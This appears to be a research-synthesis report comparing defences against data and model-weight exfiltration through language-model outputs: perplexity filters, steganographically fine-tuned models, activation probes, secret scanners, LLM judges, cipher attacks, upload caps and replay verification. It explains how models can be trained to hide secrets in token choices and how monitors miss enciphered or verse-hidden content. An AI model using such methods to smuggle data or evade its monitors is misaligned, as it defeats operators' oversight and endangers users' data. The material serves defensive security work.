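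Most of the fine-tuned models still wrote coherent text. The perplexity of the outputs rose but stayed within the range that heavy fine-tuning typically produces. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and common sense suffered more, with average losses of about 9 to 33 percentage points. Mixing ordinary examples into the training data usually recovered much of this loss and didn't remove the hidden channel. The researchers measured the perplexity of outputs but didn't test a filter with a threshold and a false positive rate.

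They also prove a lower bound on perplexity. Suppose the message dictates which of n equally likely groups each token must come from, so that a token carries log₂ n bits. Then

perplexity ≥ 2^((n−1)/n)

The proof considers a fine-tuned model that splits its probability equally between the token the message requires and the original model's most likely token. That most likely token then has a surprisal of one bit, or zero when the two tokens are the same, which happens one time in n with n groups. The bound is 1.41 with two groups (one hidden bit per token) and just under 2 with 1,024 groups (10 bits), and it never exceeds 2 however many groups there are.

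This result is consistent with the counting bound, even though it seems to allow 10 hidden bits per token at a perplexity of 2, because the two use different perplexities. The perplexity in the formula measures how well the fine-tuned model predicts the original model's choices, whereas a filter measures how well a reference model predicts the reply. Replies that carried 10 arbitrary bits per token would still have an average surprisal of at least 10 bits per token under any reference model, which is a perplexity of at least 1,024, so a filter might well flag them.

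Westphal and colleagues also calculate that hiding 10 bits per token could shift the model's probabilities by as little as 0.038 bits per token (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Their example assumes that the token needed to encode the message has a probability of 0.3. At most three tokens can have that probability at once, and encoding 10 bits takes 1,024 groups of tokens, so the assumption can't hold for most groups. The theory doesn't show, then, that such large messages could get past a filter. The experiments are more worrying because hiding one bit per token requires a perplexity of only 2, well below that of ordinary prose.

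### Looking inside the model

Fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities even when nobody has hidden anything, so Westphal and colleagues looked for evidence in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each token. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the secret from those numbers. If the probes did much better on a fine-tuned model than on the original, the training had probably taught the model to prepare the secret for inclusion in its reply.

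The researchers collected activations from four layers while each model answered 1,000 prompts, each with a different secret. The prompts differed in style from the training data. One set of probes predicted the 32 hidden bits, which requires the defender to know the encoding. At the last layer, these probes usually got 95 to 100% of the bits right in the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% in the original models. They were less accurate on one of the encodings and on a fully fine-tuned version of Ministral, one of the 8-billion-parameter models.

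The researchers also tested whether another probe could recover a numerical representation of the secret itself without knowing the encoding. It did better on the fine-tuned models than on the originals in all the main tests. The signal persisted when the researchers mixed in ordinary training data, and the bit probes then reached at least 96% in 15 of 16 configurations. In a control experiment, the researchers scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the reply. The bit probes then detected tampering in only three of eight cases, while the probe for the secret itself still worked on every model except the fully fine-tuned Ministral.

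A company could use such probes to check a model from an outside supplier before deploying it. It would need access to the activations, an untampered model for comparison and some idea of what kind of secret to plant in the test prompts. Westphal and colleagues warn that future training methods might avoid detection. The probes would also be little use against the thief in case B, who changes only how the server picks tokens.

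### Should the operator compress the output instead?

Readers of Karvonen's post raised the problem of hidden data almost at once. One commenter argued that the proposal doesn't work, and that compressing the output is strictly better than testing whether it could be compressed. The argument has three premises:

1. An attacker with full control of the data centre controls how the model draws its tokens, so he can encode whatever he likes in the choices that natural language leaves open.
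2. A text with low perplexity is one that a language model can compress.
3. If the operator can compress the output, he can send the compressed version and cap the total number of bits that leave.

The steganography theorem supports the first premise, and the second follows from how arithmetic coding works. The third requires a machine outside the data centre that can decompress the text. That machine needs its own copy of the model used for compression, so Redwood Research recommends a model weak enough that its theft wouldn't matter much.

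The commenter preferred compression for two reasons. An operator can enforce a physical limit on the number of bits more securely than a judgement about language. Compression can also remove the entropy of the large model's choices, which a perplexity filter has to let through. If the sampling procedure takes part in the compression, the data centre ideally sends only the bits that correct the small model's predictions. Suppose the large model's entropy is 2 bits per token and the mismatch with the small model adds 0.5 bits. A filter has to allow at least 2.5 bits per token, while the ideal compression scheme sends 0.5.

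Even without this refinement, compression also allows a tighter limit than a filter does. A filter's threshold must be high enough to pass the most surprising legitimate replies, but a limit on total compressed size only has to cover the average reply, with some slack for busy periods. If replies average 3 bits per token and the threshold is 5, a thief who controlled all the traffic could send up to 5 bits per token past the filter, but not much more than 3 under the limit.

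A reply in the thread disputes the first premise. The attacker may control only some of the machines, and the operator may find it easier to secure the single internet connection than everything inside the data centre. A filter on that connection would then run on a machine the attacker hasn't compromised. The reply also suggests using both defences, with the filter before the compression step, because well-compressed data looks random and a filter placed afterwards would flag everything.

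The filter is more useful when the attacker controls only some of the servers. Suppose he controls 1% of the servers in the earlier example, or 10 gigabytes of tokens a day. Without a filter, he could fill them with raw data and move two terabytes in 200 days. A limit on the whole data centre's traffic might not catch the extra volume, because the limit has to leave slack. A filter with a threshold of 32 would lengthen the theft to at least 680 days, by which time the company may have replaced the model. The filter slows the theft by a factor of 3.4 in both cases, but an attacker who controlled every server could still finish in 6.8 days.

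The person defending the filter also said that colleagues had hidden information in text using a small version of GPT-2. They found a major trade-off between how natural the text looked and how much information it carried, but the commenter gave no numbers. The commenter added that the trade-off would probably be worse for an attacker who didn't know the small model, and later suggested retraining or changing that model from time to time. For the reasons given earlier, such changes would do little against an attacker who copies the generating model's own distribution.

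Another commenter suggested regularly changing the weights into equivalent versions, so that parts taken from different versions don't fit together. A thief would then have to collect all the data from one version before the next replaced it, and slowing the theft even modestly could make that impossible. The commenter warned that some changes, like reordering a layer's neurons, are fairly easy to undo, and asked whether anyone knew an efficient way to make changes that are harder to undo.

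The objection is convincing when an attacker controls the whole data centre, at least if the operator can trust the compressor and the limit. "Strictly better" is too strong when the attacker controls only a few machines, because a limit on the total doesn't show which replies are suspicious. Karvonen later co-authored the paper by Rinberg and colleagues, which describes perplexity filtering as a first defence that needs few resources but leaves a substantial gap.

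### One short secret

Model weights are hard to leak through text because they are so large, but a key or a password is much smaller. A 256-bit encryption key takes 16 tokens at 17 bits per token, and 52 tokens at the 5 bits that a perplexity threshold of 32 allows. At one bit per token, it takes 256 tokens, which still fit easily in one chatbot reply. To stretch the key over 1,000 tokens, the operator would have to set the threshold at about 1.2, and the filter would then flag nearly all ordinary prose.

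The attacker in case A doesn't control how the model draws its tokens, which makes hidden encoding harder. Westphal and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter models on 500,000 pairs of prompts and secrets, with three sample replies each, and many secrets still came out wrong. An instruction hidden in a web page would probably work less reliably than that training, although they didn't test instructions, and more capable models might follow them better. A one-bit error makes a key useless but may not matter much in an email.

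A thief on a compromised server who wants a user's key can choose the tokens himself and needs only one reply, so slowing him down or looking for a pattern over many days would not help.

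## How does it compare with screens that inspect the content of an output?

A perplexity filter can't detect a password or a customer's address in a fluent reply, because it measures only how predictable the words are. A content screen searches for the sensitive information itself. Companies already run such checks, called data loss prevention, on emails and uploaded files. Many of the published tests used documents or program code rather than prompts or outputs.

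It is easiest to compare the methods on a single leak. Suppose an attacker in case A gets a shop's assistant to send out this sentence:

"The customer is Maria Keller of 22 Harbour Street, Leeds, and her card number is 4111 1111 1111 1111."

The card number is a dummy that developers use for testing. In Base64, the sentence's 101 characters become 136, starting with VGhlIGN1c3RvbWVyIGlz. If the attacker encrypts the sentence first, a common encryption method adds 28 bytes, and the Base64 string is 172 characters long.

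A perplexity filter that scores text in windows should flag the encrypted version, but should flag the Base64 version only if the reference model can't decode it. It would probably pass the plain sentence. The digits of a real card number might raise the score of one window, but an order number would have the same effect.

### Pattern matching and secret scanners

A pattern describes the form of a string, such as four groups of four digits or a key that starts with a supplier's fixed prefix. Programmers usually write patterns as regular expressions, a compact notation for text searches. A scanner can also check the last digit of a card number, a checksum that nine out of ten random 16-digit numbers fail.

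An operator who has a list of the actual secrets can search for exact copies instead. This finds passwords that have no recognisable format, and false alarms are very rare for long random keys because a chance match is practically impossible. But the operator has to keep the list up to date and protect it from theft.

Both methods can catch unencoded secrets that a perplexity filter misses. In the example, a pattern would match the card number in the plain sentence. The name and address have no fixed format, so the scanner would need to compare them with the customer database. Neither method would find anything in the Base64 or encrypted version.

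Patterns also run very quickly. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) measured 0.2 milliseconds per document for a set of 48 patterns. At that speed, one machine could check 10 million replies in about 33 minutes.

Three papers tested the accuracy of secret scanners. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested them on the code of live web applications with 194 known secrets. *IssueGuard* (2026) used reports that programmers post on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) used artificial collections of 400 secrets and 700 harmless strings. TruffleHog and Gitleaks are widely used scanners. Recall is the share of secrets that a scanner finds.

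| Text searched | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application code | TruffleHog | 89.9% | 36.6% |
| Web application code | SecretSifter | 86.3% | 77.8% |
| GitHub reports | TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| GitHub reports | Gitleaks | 49.1% | 90.2% |
| GitHub reports | Fine-tuned language-model classifier | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| Artificial strings, two collections | Gitleaks | 100% | 80% and 90% |

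TruffleHog found nearly all the secrets in one kind of text and about a third in another, so an operator can't assume these figures would hold for chatbot replies. Precision would probably be lower, because leaks are likely to be much rarer in replies than secrets were in these collections.

A scanner can miss a secret because of the text around it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing* reports that, of sixteen characters that commonly follow a key in real code, eight caused Gitleaks to miss the key. TruffleHog missed every Amazon access key that appeared by itself, but found them all when the matching secret key was also present. A chatbot may put a key in a table or at the end of a sentence, so an operator would have to test the scanner's patterns on that kind of text.

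Scanners also raise many false alarms. On ten popular code repositories, *Argus* (2025) counted 370 from TruffleHog and 635 from Gitleaks. One scanner in *Secrets That Survive Everything* raised 1,402 on minified web code, which is also a problem for perplexity filters. Placeholder keys in tutorials also often cause false alarms, and scanners that look for random-looking strings have the problem with hashes described earlier.

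A pattern also can't show who is entitled to see the data. If Maria Keller asks the shop's assistant which card she has on file, the reply may contain the same digits as the leak. The operator has to give the scanner a separate way to determine who may see them, for example by letting it check which customer has logged in.

### Decoding before scanning

A screen has to undo the Base64 encoding before it can find the customer record. It looks for runs of characters that fit a known encoding, decodes each run and applies its patterns to the result. If the result also looks encoded, the screen repeats the process up to a fixed number of times. This would recover the whole sentence about Maria Keller, and the pattern for card numbers would then match.

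False matches are unlikely when the string is long. Only 95 of the 256 byte values are printable ASCII characters, so 20 random bytes would all be printable about once in 400 million tries. Decoding can also explain some of the perplexity filter's false alarms, such as a Base64 string that turns out to be a valid image. But a string that decodes to meaningless bytes could be a harmless random identifier or an encrypted customer record.

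Shift ciphers need a different test, because every shift turns letters into other letters and the characters alone don't show which shift is correct. The screen can try all 25 shifts and compute the perplexity of each result. The correct one should have a much lower perplexity than the others, so low perplexity is evidence of a hidden message here, whereas a perplexity filter normally flags high perplexity. A simple shift cipher leaves digits unchanged, so an ordinary pattern search would find Maria Keller's card number without any decoding.

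An operator with a list of secrets can search outputs directly for their encoded forms. Base64 encodes text in groups of three bytes, and a secret inside a longer text can begin at any of the three positions in a group. Each position gives a different encoded string, so the operator has to search for three versions of every secret.

Decoding takes little computation if the screen tries only a few encodings, but the number of combinations grows quickly when an attacker applies several in a row. Thirty possible encodings give 27,000 sequences of three, although the screen can rule out most of them by checking the characters in the string. The screen can also miss a string that the attacker has split across table rows or several replies.

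The method finds only encodings that the operator thought to include. It would miss a private code such as the word list described earlier, but a perplexity filter may flag it. The method also cannot decode encrypted data unless the operator has the key. A limited search found no published error rates for this method on model outputs.

### Classifiers and language-model judges

Pattern matching is poor at detecting information that is sensitive only because of its context. In *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat*, a study published in May by the security-training organisation SANS, Davis (2026) argues that this is a serious weakness in company software for preventing data loss. According to Davis, most of that software still relies on regular expressions or keywords and is not keeping up with the use of chatbots. The study examines whether both large and small language models can classify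 sensitive data well. It concerns what employees upload to a chatbot, but the same kind of classifier could be applied to replies.

A classifier of this kind assigns a text to a category, such as medical data or safe material. Developers can train a model for the task or give written instructions to a general-purpose model, which researchers then call a judge. Either could recognise the sentence about Maria Keller as a customer record even if it contained no card number.

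Dobrovolskyi compared patterns, judges and a fine-tuned model, TorchSight, on 1,000 artificial documents. Of these, 150 contained passwords or other credentials and 250 were safe, including some designed to look dangerous.

| Screen | Credential documents classified correctly | Safe documents flagged | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 patterns | 84.0% | 12.8% | 0.2 milliseconds |
| TorchSight | 96.0% | 2.0% | 4.4 seconds |
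| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 22.4% | about 13 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 33.2% | about 6 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 48.8% | about 24 seconds |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 63.2% | about 14 seconds |

The patterns identified none of the medical or confidential documents, while TorchSight identified 68% of the medical ones and all of the confidential ones. The general-purpose models caught nearly every credential but flagged far too many safe documents to be practical. Those models date from 2025, and Dobrovolskyi gave them all the same instructions, without adapting the wording to each. He also developed TorchSight and trained it on the test's categories, which gave it an advantage. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 was smaller on 500 documents from public collections, where TorchSight classified 93.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 86.4% correctly.

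Even TorchSight's false positive rate would mean 200,000 false alarms a day for the service with 10 million replies in the earlier example. At 4.4 seconds per reply, running it on every reply would occupy about 510 machines around the clock if each handled one reply at a time. It makes more sense to pick out candidates by pattern matching, which takes little compute, and have a model check only those. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on 3,000 strings from program code that patterns had flagged. Half were real secrets, so accepting every string would give a precision of 50%. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98.5%.

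In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) tested several screens on model outputs. They put invented personal details, such as names and card numbers, into the prompts of six models and then asked the models for them. The screens checked both the answers and the reasoning that preceded them. Claude Opus, used as a judge, had an average recall of 84.8% across the six models. GLiNER2, a small model for finding names and similar items, averaged 56.0%, and simple pattern matching averaged 41.4%.

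The best screen depended on which model had written the text. On a score weighted most heavily towards card and social security numbers, screening with Claude Opus scored more than 99% on outputs from Llama and Mixtral but only 25.6% on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Pattern matching did best on DeepSeek-R1, at 63.7%. Ahrend and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning disguised the details, but this doesn't fit well with their test, which counted only copies that matched the original details.

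Judges can also make mistakes on plain text that a person would easily understand. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that language models mistake some human names for other things. In one experiment on summarising conversations, ambiguous names could leak four times as often when nearby text happened to look like an instruction. An attacker could presumably write such text on purpose.

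### When a judge can't read the text

If an operator asks a judge model whether a reply contains customer data and the model can't decode the string, it has no evidence of customer data and may well answer no. A perplexity filter can still flag the reply because unreadable text raises its score.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tested OpenAI's moderation service, a classifier for harmful text, on harmful prompts translated into seven ciphers. The service caught none of the prompts in six of the ciphers and 0.2% of those in the seventh.

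An operator can instruct the judge to reject anything it can't read. Youstra and colleagues did this with a version of Claude Sonnet, and it caught every request in the five ciphers that produce obvious gibberish. It did much worse on two ciphers that hide a message in lines of ordinary-looking verse, missing more than half the requests in one of them. Every request in cipher was harmful, so the test doesn't show whether Claude decoded the gibberish or rejected it just for being unreadable. A judge that rejects all unreadable text would flag legitimate hashes and encoded images, as a perplexity filter does, and would probably cost much more to run.

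### Probes inside the generating model

A probe checks the generating model's activations, which are the model's internal numbers, for signs of a leak. Westphal and colleagues used probes this way on models trained to hide secrets. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A high total means the activations resemble those from the harmful examples in the probe's training data.

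Youstra and colleagues studied a related danger that arises when companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer can teach the model a cipher and then train it to answer harmful requests written in that cipher. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on different ciphers and on harmless tasks. They trained a single probe on activations from several of these copies and tested it on new requests, including some in ciphers absent from its training data.

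The table compares the true positive rate (the share of harmful prompts caught) for the probe, the Claude monitor and self-reflection. In self-reflection, the fine-tuned model itself judges the input.

| Monitor | Five number and letter ciphers | Message in the first word of each line | Message in the last word of each line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 96.8% to 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Claude monitor | 100% | 45.8% | 80.7% |
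| Self-reflection | 99.7% to 99.9% | 87.4% | 88.5% |

The probe's training data included the first-word cipher, so the last column is a fairer test. On the five other ciphers, Claude and self-reflection did at least as well as the probe on average. Self-reflection has another weakness because the attacker who trains the model can also train it to give false answers about itself.

Youstra and colleagues plot the false positive rates but don't tabulate them. The probe caught more attacks than the other monitors at every false positive rate plotted, and they describe its own false positive rate as low to moderate. They tested the copies fine-tuned for harmless tasks with both ordinary questions and harmful requests in plain English. The probe was at least 99.6% accurate on each set, while Claude's accuracy ranged from 83.0% to 99.7% and self-reflection's from 86.0% to 99.9%. These figures count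 both missed attacks and false alarms as errors.

In the experiment, the probe detected harmful requests, not stolen data, and wasn't tested against attackers who knew about it and tried to avoid it. When trained only on plain text, the probe had limited success with new ciphers, but adding a single family of ciphers to the training data greatly improved its performance.

A probe can find only what the generating model has understood. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, April 2026) showed this with five ciphers and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

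The probes reached an AUROC of only about 60% on enciphered inputs, because the model couldn't read the ciphers. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to read them, the same probe reached 98.85% without retraining, close to its 99.90% on plain text.

An AUROC of 98.85% doesn't guarantee good performance at the low false positive rates that operators need. At worst, a detector with that AUROC could catch nothing at false positive rates below 1.15%. He and colleagues don't report how many attacks in cipher the probe caught at a fixed low false positive rate. They also warn that an attacker could weaken the probe's signal, as with perplexity, by surrounding harmful material with harmless text.

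Probes and perplexity filters therefore tend to fail under opposite conditions. If a model can't read a cipher, a probe on it has little information to detect, but the model usually assigns the text a high perplexity. As the model learns the cipher, the probe improves and the perplexity falls. An operator could combine a probe on a capable generating model with a perplexity filter whose reference model is poor at ciphers.

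A probe takes little extra computation because the generating model has already produced the activations. The probe in He and colleagues' tests had 262,000 parameters, compared with about 90 million for a classifier made by fine-tuning the same model. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, and a business that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access. In case B, the attacker could also falsify the activations, or replace the text after the probe has read it.

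### The customer record under each screen

The table applies the findings above to the sentence about Maria Keller. The entries are predictions, since nobody has run this comparison.

| Screen | Plain sentence | Base64 | Encrypted, then Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Probably misses it | Catches it if the reference model can't decode it | Catches it |
| Patterns | Catch the card number | Miss it | Miss it |
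| Decoding, then patterns | Catches the card number | Catches the card number | Misses it |
| Language-model judge | Probably catches it | Catches it if the judge can decode it | Misses it, unless told to flag unreadable text |
| Probe trained on leaks | May catch it | May catch it if the model does the encoding | Uncertain |

The probe's entries are the least certain because neither study trained probes to recognise stolen customer data. Language models also have difficulty encrypting text unaided. Youstra and colleagues dropped two stronger ciphers from their test because the fine-tuned model couldn't write harmful answers in them. An attacker in case A would probably have to get the model to run an encryption program. A probe might detect the decision to do so, even though the model can't interpret the encrypted string.

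A content check can catch plain-text leaks that a perplexity filter misses, the filter can catch encrypted leaks that the content check misses, and both can catch leaks in Base64. For example, suppose a service has 100 leaks, of which 60 are in plain text, 30 in Base64 and 10 encrypted. Assume that a content check using decoding and pattern matching catches 90% of the plain-text and Base64 leaks but no encrypted ones, while the perplexity filter catches 90% of the Base64 and encrypted leaks but no plain-text ones. The content check alone finds 81 leaks and the filter alone finds 36. Together they find between 90 and 93, depending on how many Base64 leaks both miss.

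If a reply is flagged whenever either screen flags it, their false alarms also add up. If each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate can reach 0.2%, or 20,000 false alarms a day for the service with 10 million daily replies. An operator can reduce the number by applying further checks to the flagged replies. Pattern matching and the perplexity filter both have to run on every reply, since each catches leaks that the other misses. The operator can then use the decoder to try to explain the strings with high perplexity, and have a judge examine the remaining readable text. If the reference model decodes Base64 too well, the operator can use characters per token to select strings for the decoder instead.

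None of these checks can tell Maria Keller's encrypted record from a legitimate random string by its content. The operator can only check where the string came from or withhold every random string with no known source.

Perplexity adds more in case B when a thief sends raw or encrypted model weights. Weights contain no names, addresses or card numbers, so most content checks can catch them only by their long runs of digits. But if the thief hides the data in the choice between likely words, pattern matching and decoding find nothing, and a judge would see an ordinary answer to a customer's question.

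## How does it compare with limits on how much can leave and where it can go?

Limits on how much data can leave and where it can go work even if nobody recognises the leak. Capping volume suits case B, the theft of model weights, because the weights are so large. Restricting destinations suits case A, where the attacker has to get a small secret to a place he can read. Replay verification, which re-runs the model to check its replies, also limits volume because it leaves a thief very few tokens to choose between.

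### Upload limits

Brown and colleagues credit Greenblatt (2024) with the idea of upload limits for language-model servers. The operator caps outgoing data at little more than customers need. If the cap allows less data out over the model's lifetime than the weights contain, even a thief who controls every server can't steal all the weights.

Greenblatt thought this might be feasible because of how companies split their spending between training a model and running it. A common rule for efficient training is to use about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, one of the numbers that make up the weights. If customers were going to use vastly more tokens than the model was trained on, the developer would do better to spend more on training. He therefore expected a top model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and possibly fewer. Most of these would be prompts,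 which don't have to leave the data centre.

His example was a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. That makes 800 trillion tokens. Whether the output is smaller than the weights depends on how well the operator can compress it:

| Bits per token after compression | Total output | Compared with the weights |
|---|---|---|
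| 0.1 | 10 terabytes | one tenth |
| 1 | 100 terabytes | equal |
| 3 | 300 terabytes | three times |

Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits. An early experiment with small models got below 1 bit on text generated without randomness, but 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. He thought there was about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply stop any theft that didn't involve a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful defence. He later found the idea somewhat less compelling because companies had started to serve smaller models, which take less time to steal.

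Rinberg and colleagues report that at least one developer, Anthropic, limits the data leaving its secure systems. They cite the company's May 2025 announcement of stronger security measures.

### Stolen weights can be compressed too

A cap on outgoing data that looks safe for the full weights may be too high if the thief compresses them first. Companies already compress models to make them run faster, but their compressed models have to be usable immediately. A thief can compress the weights further, because he can accept a damaged copy and repair it later on his own computers.

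Brown and colleagues designed a method for compressing a model's weights so that a thief has less data to send. It divides each layer's weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest entry in a short list of typical groups. The thief then sends only the list and the entry numbers. The method compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After the theft, further training restores most of the ability lost to compression.

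Brown and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-1.5B and reduced its weights to 1.15 bits per parameter. They call this a 16-fold compression, but it is closer to 14-fold when starting from the usual 16 bits. They then repaired the model by training it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text in the original training. After the repair, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was only 1.6% lower than the original's. The same training applied to random weights produced a model that did no better than guessing, so the compressed weights must have preserved the knowledge.

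The evidence for 100-fold compression is weaker. For Llama 3 70B, the compressed weights differed little from the originals down to 0.1 bits per parameter, which would be 160-fold compression, but no results are reported for how well a model restored from those weights performs. A 7-billion-parameter model compressed to about 1.5 bits per parameter scored 48.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, although its repair used only 50 million tokens. The gain is also smaller if the company already stores its model in compressed form. Going from 4 bits per parameter to 1.15 shrinks the model 3.5-fold.

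Brown and colleagues estimate the length of a theft with a simple formula, which can be written as

days = M / (r × E × N × s)

M is the size of the weights in bits, r is the thief's compression factor, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of output bits that carry stolen data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing the theft each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)^days. The table applies this to two terabytes of weights, with 10 gigabytes of stolen data leaving per day and p at 1%.

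| Compression of the weights | Days needed | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 13% |
| 16-fold | 12.5 | 88% |
| 100-fold | 2 | 98% |

An operator can respond by lowering the cap, if customers' needs allow it. Brown and colleagues also tested ways to protect the weights, and preferred a hidden watermark that lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. The watermark adds little overhead and is fairly robust, but it helps only after the theft.

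A perplexity filter reduces s in the formula, but compressing the data 16-fold more than cancels the 3.4-fold slowdown that a threshold of 32 guarantees. The filter is still useful alongside a cap. A cap only shows that too much data is leaving, while the filter can point to particular replies, and so to the server or account they came from.

### Compressing the output

The operator can set a lower cap if he can make legitimate replies shorter. Arithmetic coding, the method behind the compression figures given earlier, represents a text as a segment of the line from 0 to 1. Each possible first token gets a part of the line whose length equals the token's probability. The coder takes the part for the actual first token, divides it among the possible second tokens in the same way, and continues to the end of the text.

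With the earlier probabilities for "She drank hot tea", the first token narrows the line to 1/16 of its length, and the next three narrow the remaining segment to 1/64, then 1/32, then 1/2 of its length. The final segment is 1/65,536 of the line, so about 16 bits are enough to identify it. Sending the four tokens uncompressed, at 17 bits each, would take 68 bits. A computer outside the data centre runs the same model and divides the line in the same way to recover the tokens.

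Predictable tokens barely shorten the segment, so encoding them takes almost no bits. A random token from the whole vocabulary takes about 17 bits on average under any model. So if a thief replaces replies with encrypted weights, the compressed output grows and uses up the allowance.

In *Haiku to Opus*, Rinberg and colleagues tested three ways to reduce the data needed to send a reply. The first is the tuning described earlier, which leaves the text unchanged and cut its average compressed size from 18% to 9%. They trained a small add-on to Mistral 7B, an open model, for each of ten conversation topics. Even an add-on for the wrong topic cut the size to 13%. Code improved most, from 28% to 10%. A program that chose the add-on from the user's prompt alone cut the size to 10% overall.

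These percentages are relative to an uncompressed token of about 15 bits, so the general model used roughly 2.7 bits per token and the tuned models 1.4. The earlier figures of 5.8 and 2.9 bits are higher because they counted each token as four bytes of text. At 2.7 bits per token, the average reply has a perplexity of about 6.5 even under the general model, so a filter with a threshold of 32 would let it through.

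The second approach asks the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. On competition mathematics, this reduced the compressed size from 7.3% of the original answer's size to 3.9%. The rewritten answers were about a quarter as long, but they took more bits per character because the rewriting removed predictable phrases such as "Step 1". An operator who shortens replies to fit under a cap would therefore raise their perplexity and have to raise the filter's threshold as well.

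In the third approach, the large model sends only ten bits and no text. A small model outside drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model answers each with one bit. Rinberg and colleagues used Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the large one. Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku couldn't solve on its own, the answers let Haiku solve 23% to 72% on the easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on the harder ones.

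Haiku achieved much of this improvement without Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it recovered 19.1% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 23.3% when Opus answered. On a set of harder competition problems, Haiku did better alone. Opus also had access to the correct solution when it replied, which it wouldn't have in normal use.

This would still make the large model's weights much slower to steal. A service with 10 million replies a day would release only 12.5 megabytes a day from the large model, so leaking two terabytes of weights would take about 438 years, or about 27 years if they were compressed 16-fold. But this protects only the large model's weights. If the small model has a user's password in its prompt, an attacker can still trick it into writing the password out.

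An operator who compresses replies hardly needs a separate perplexity filter, because dividing a reply's compressed length by its number of tokens gives its mean surprisal. With almost no extra computation, the operator can use this figure to flag replies that take up an unusual share of the allowance. In the ten-bit scheme, a perplexity filter has no text from the large model to score, but it can still screen what the small model writes.

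### Replay verification

Replay verification exploits the fact that the model's random choices aren't truly random. A program computes them from a starting number called the seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can work out which tokens an honest server should have sent. Rinberg and colleagues describe a system with these steps:

1. A gateway between the model's server and the outside world logs every prompt and reply, with the seed and the version of the model.
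2. A separate, trusted machine picks some of the logged replies at random.
3. It runs the model once over each prompt and reply together, which gives the model's scores for the next token at every position.
4. It recreates the random numbers from the seed and finds the token that the server should have chosen.
5. It estimates how likely it is that harmless numerical differences could have produced the token the server actually sent.
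6. It flags tokens for which this likelihood is too low, and the security team investigates.

The third step uses the reply that was actually sent, so one differing token doesn't disrupt the comparison of the tokens after it. This step is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating the reply.

The likelihood in the fifth step matters because honest servers don't reproduce their own output perfectly. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server is handling. In the sampling method that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the highest total. If "big" totals 9.41 and "large" 9.40, a rounding difference can reverse their order. If "large" totals only 7, rounding is unlikely to explain why the server sent it.

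A thief can hide data only at positions where the check would accept more than one token. A position with two acceptable tokens can carry one bit. Rinberg and colleagues found that about 2% of positions had more than one acceptable token.

Their likelihood estimate gave about 0.1% of one model's honest tokens the worst possible score, so they added a second test, the token's rank in the model's original scores. A token with a low likelihood counts as "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it doesn't. With a rank cutoff of 8, a suspicious token can carry about 3 bits, whereas a dangerous one could carry the full 17.

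### What replay achieved

Rinberg and colleagues tested the system on honest outputs and calculated the most that a thief could hide in them. They used 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations, replies of up to 500 tokens, and four open models from the Llama and Qwen families with 3 to 30 billion parameters. With the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could hide less than 0.09 bits per token, which is less than 0.5% of the information the tokens could otherwise carry. That slows a thief by a factor of at least 200. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one, although compressing the weights 16-fold would reduce this to about 12.5 days.

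The paper gives the false positive rate for this result as below 10⁻² (1%) in one place and as 10⁻² per cent (0.01%) in another. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the paper's plots give the rate in per cent and the researchers' own summary puts it at about 0.01%. The rate is per token and counts only dangerous tokens. If errors were independent, a 500-token reply would have a 4.9% chance of containing at least one, so the rate isn't comparable with the per-reply or per-prompt rates reported for perplexity filters.

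A follow-up by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues shows how false alarms accumulate. They raised an alarm at the first dangerous token, a rule they chose themselves because Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine flags. Between 98.4% and 100% of the 250 honest replies tested set off the alarm.

Their alternative gathers evidence over many replies. At each of seven levels of strictness, it records whether a reply contains a mismatch too wide for rounding to explain easily, then compares how often this happens with the rate in honest replies. A running score starts at 1, rises when such mismatches are more frequent than expected, and triggers an alarm at 200. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitor runs, provided the traffic and servers remain like those used for calibration.

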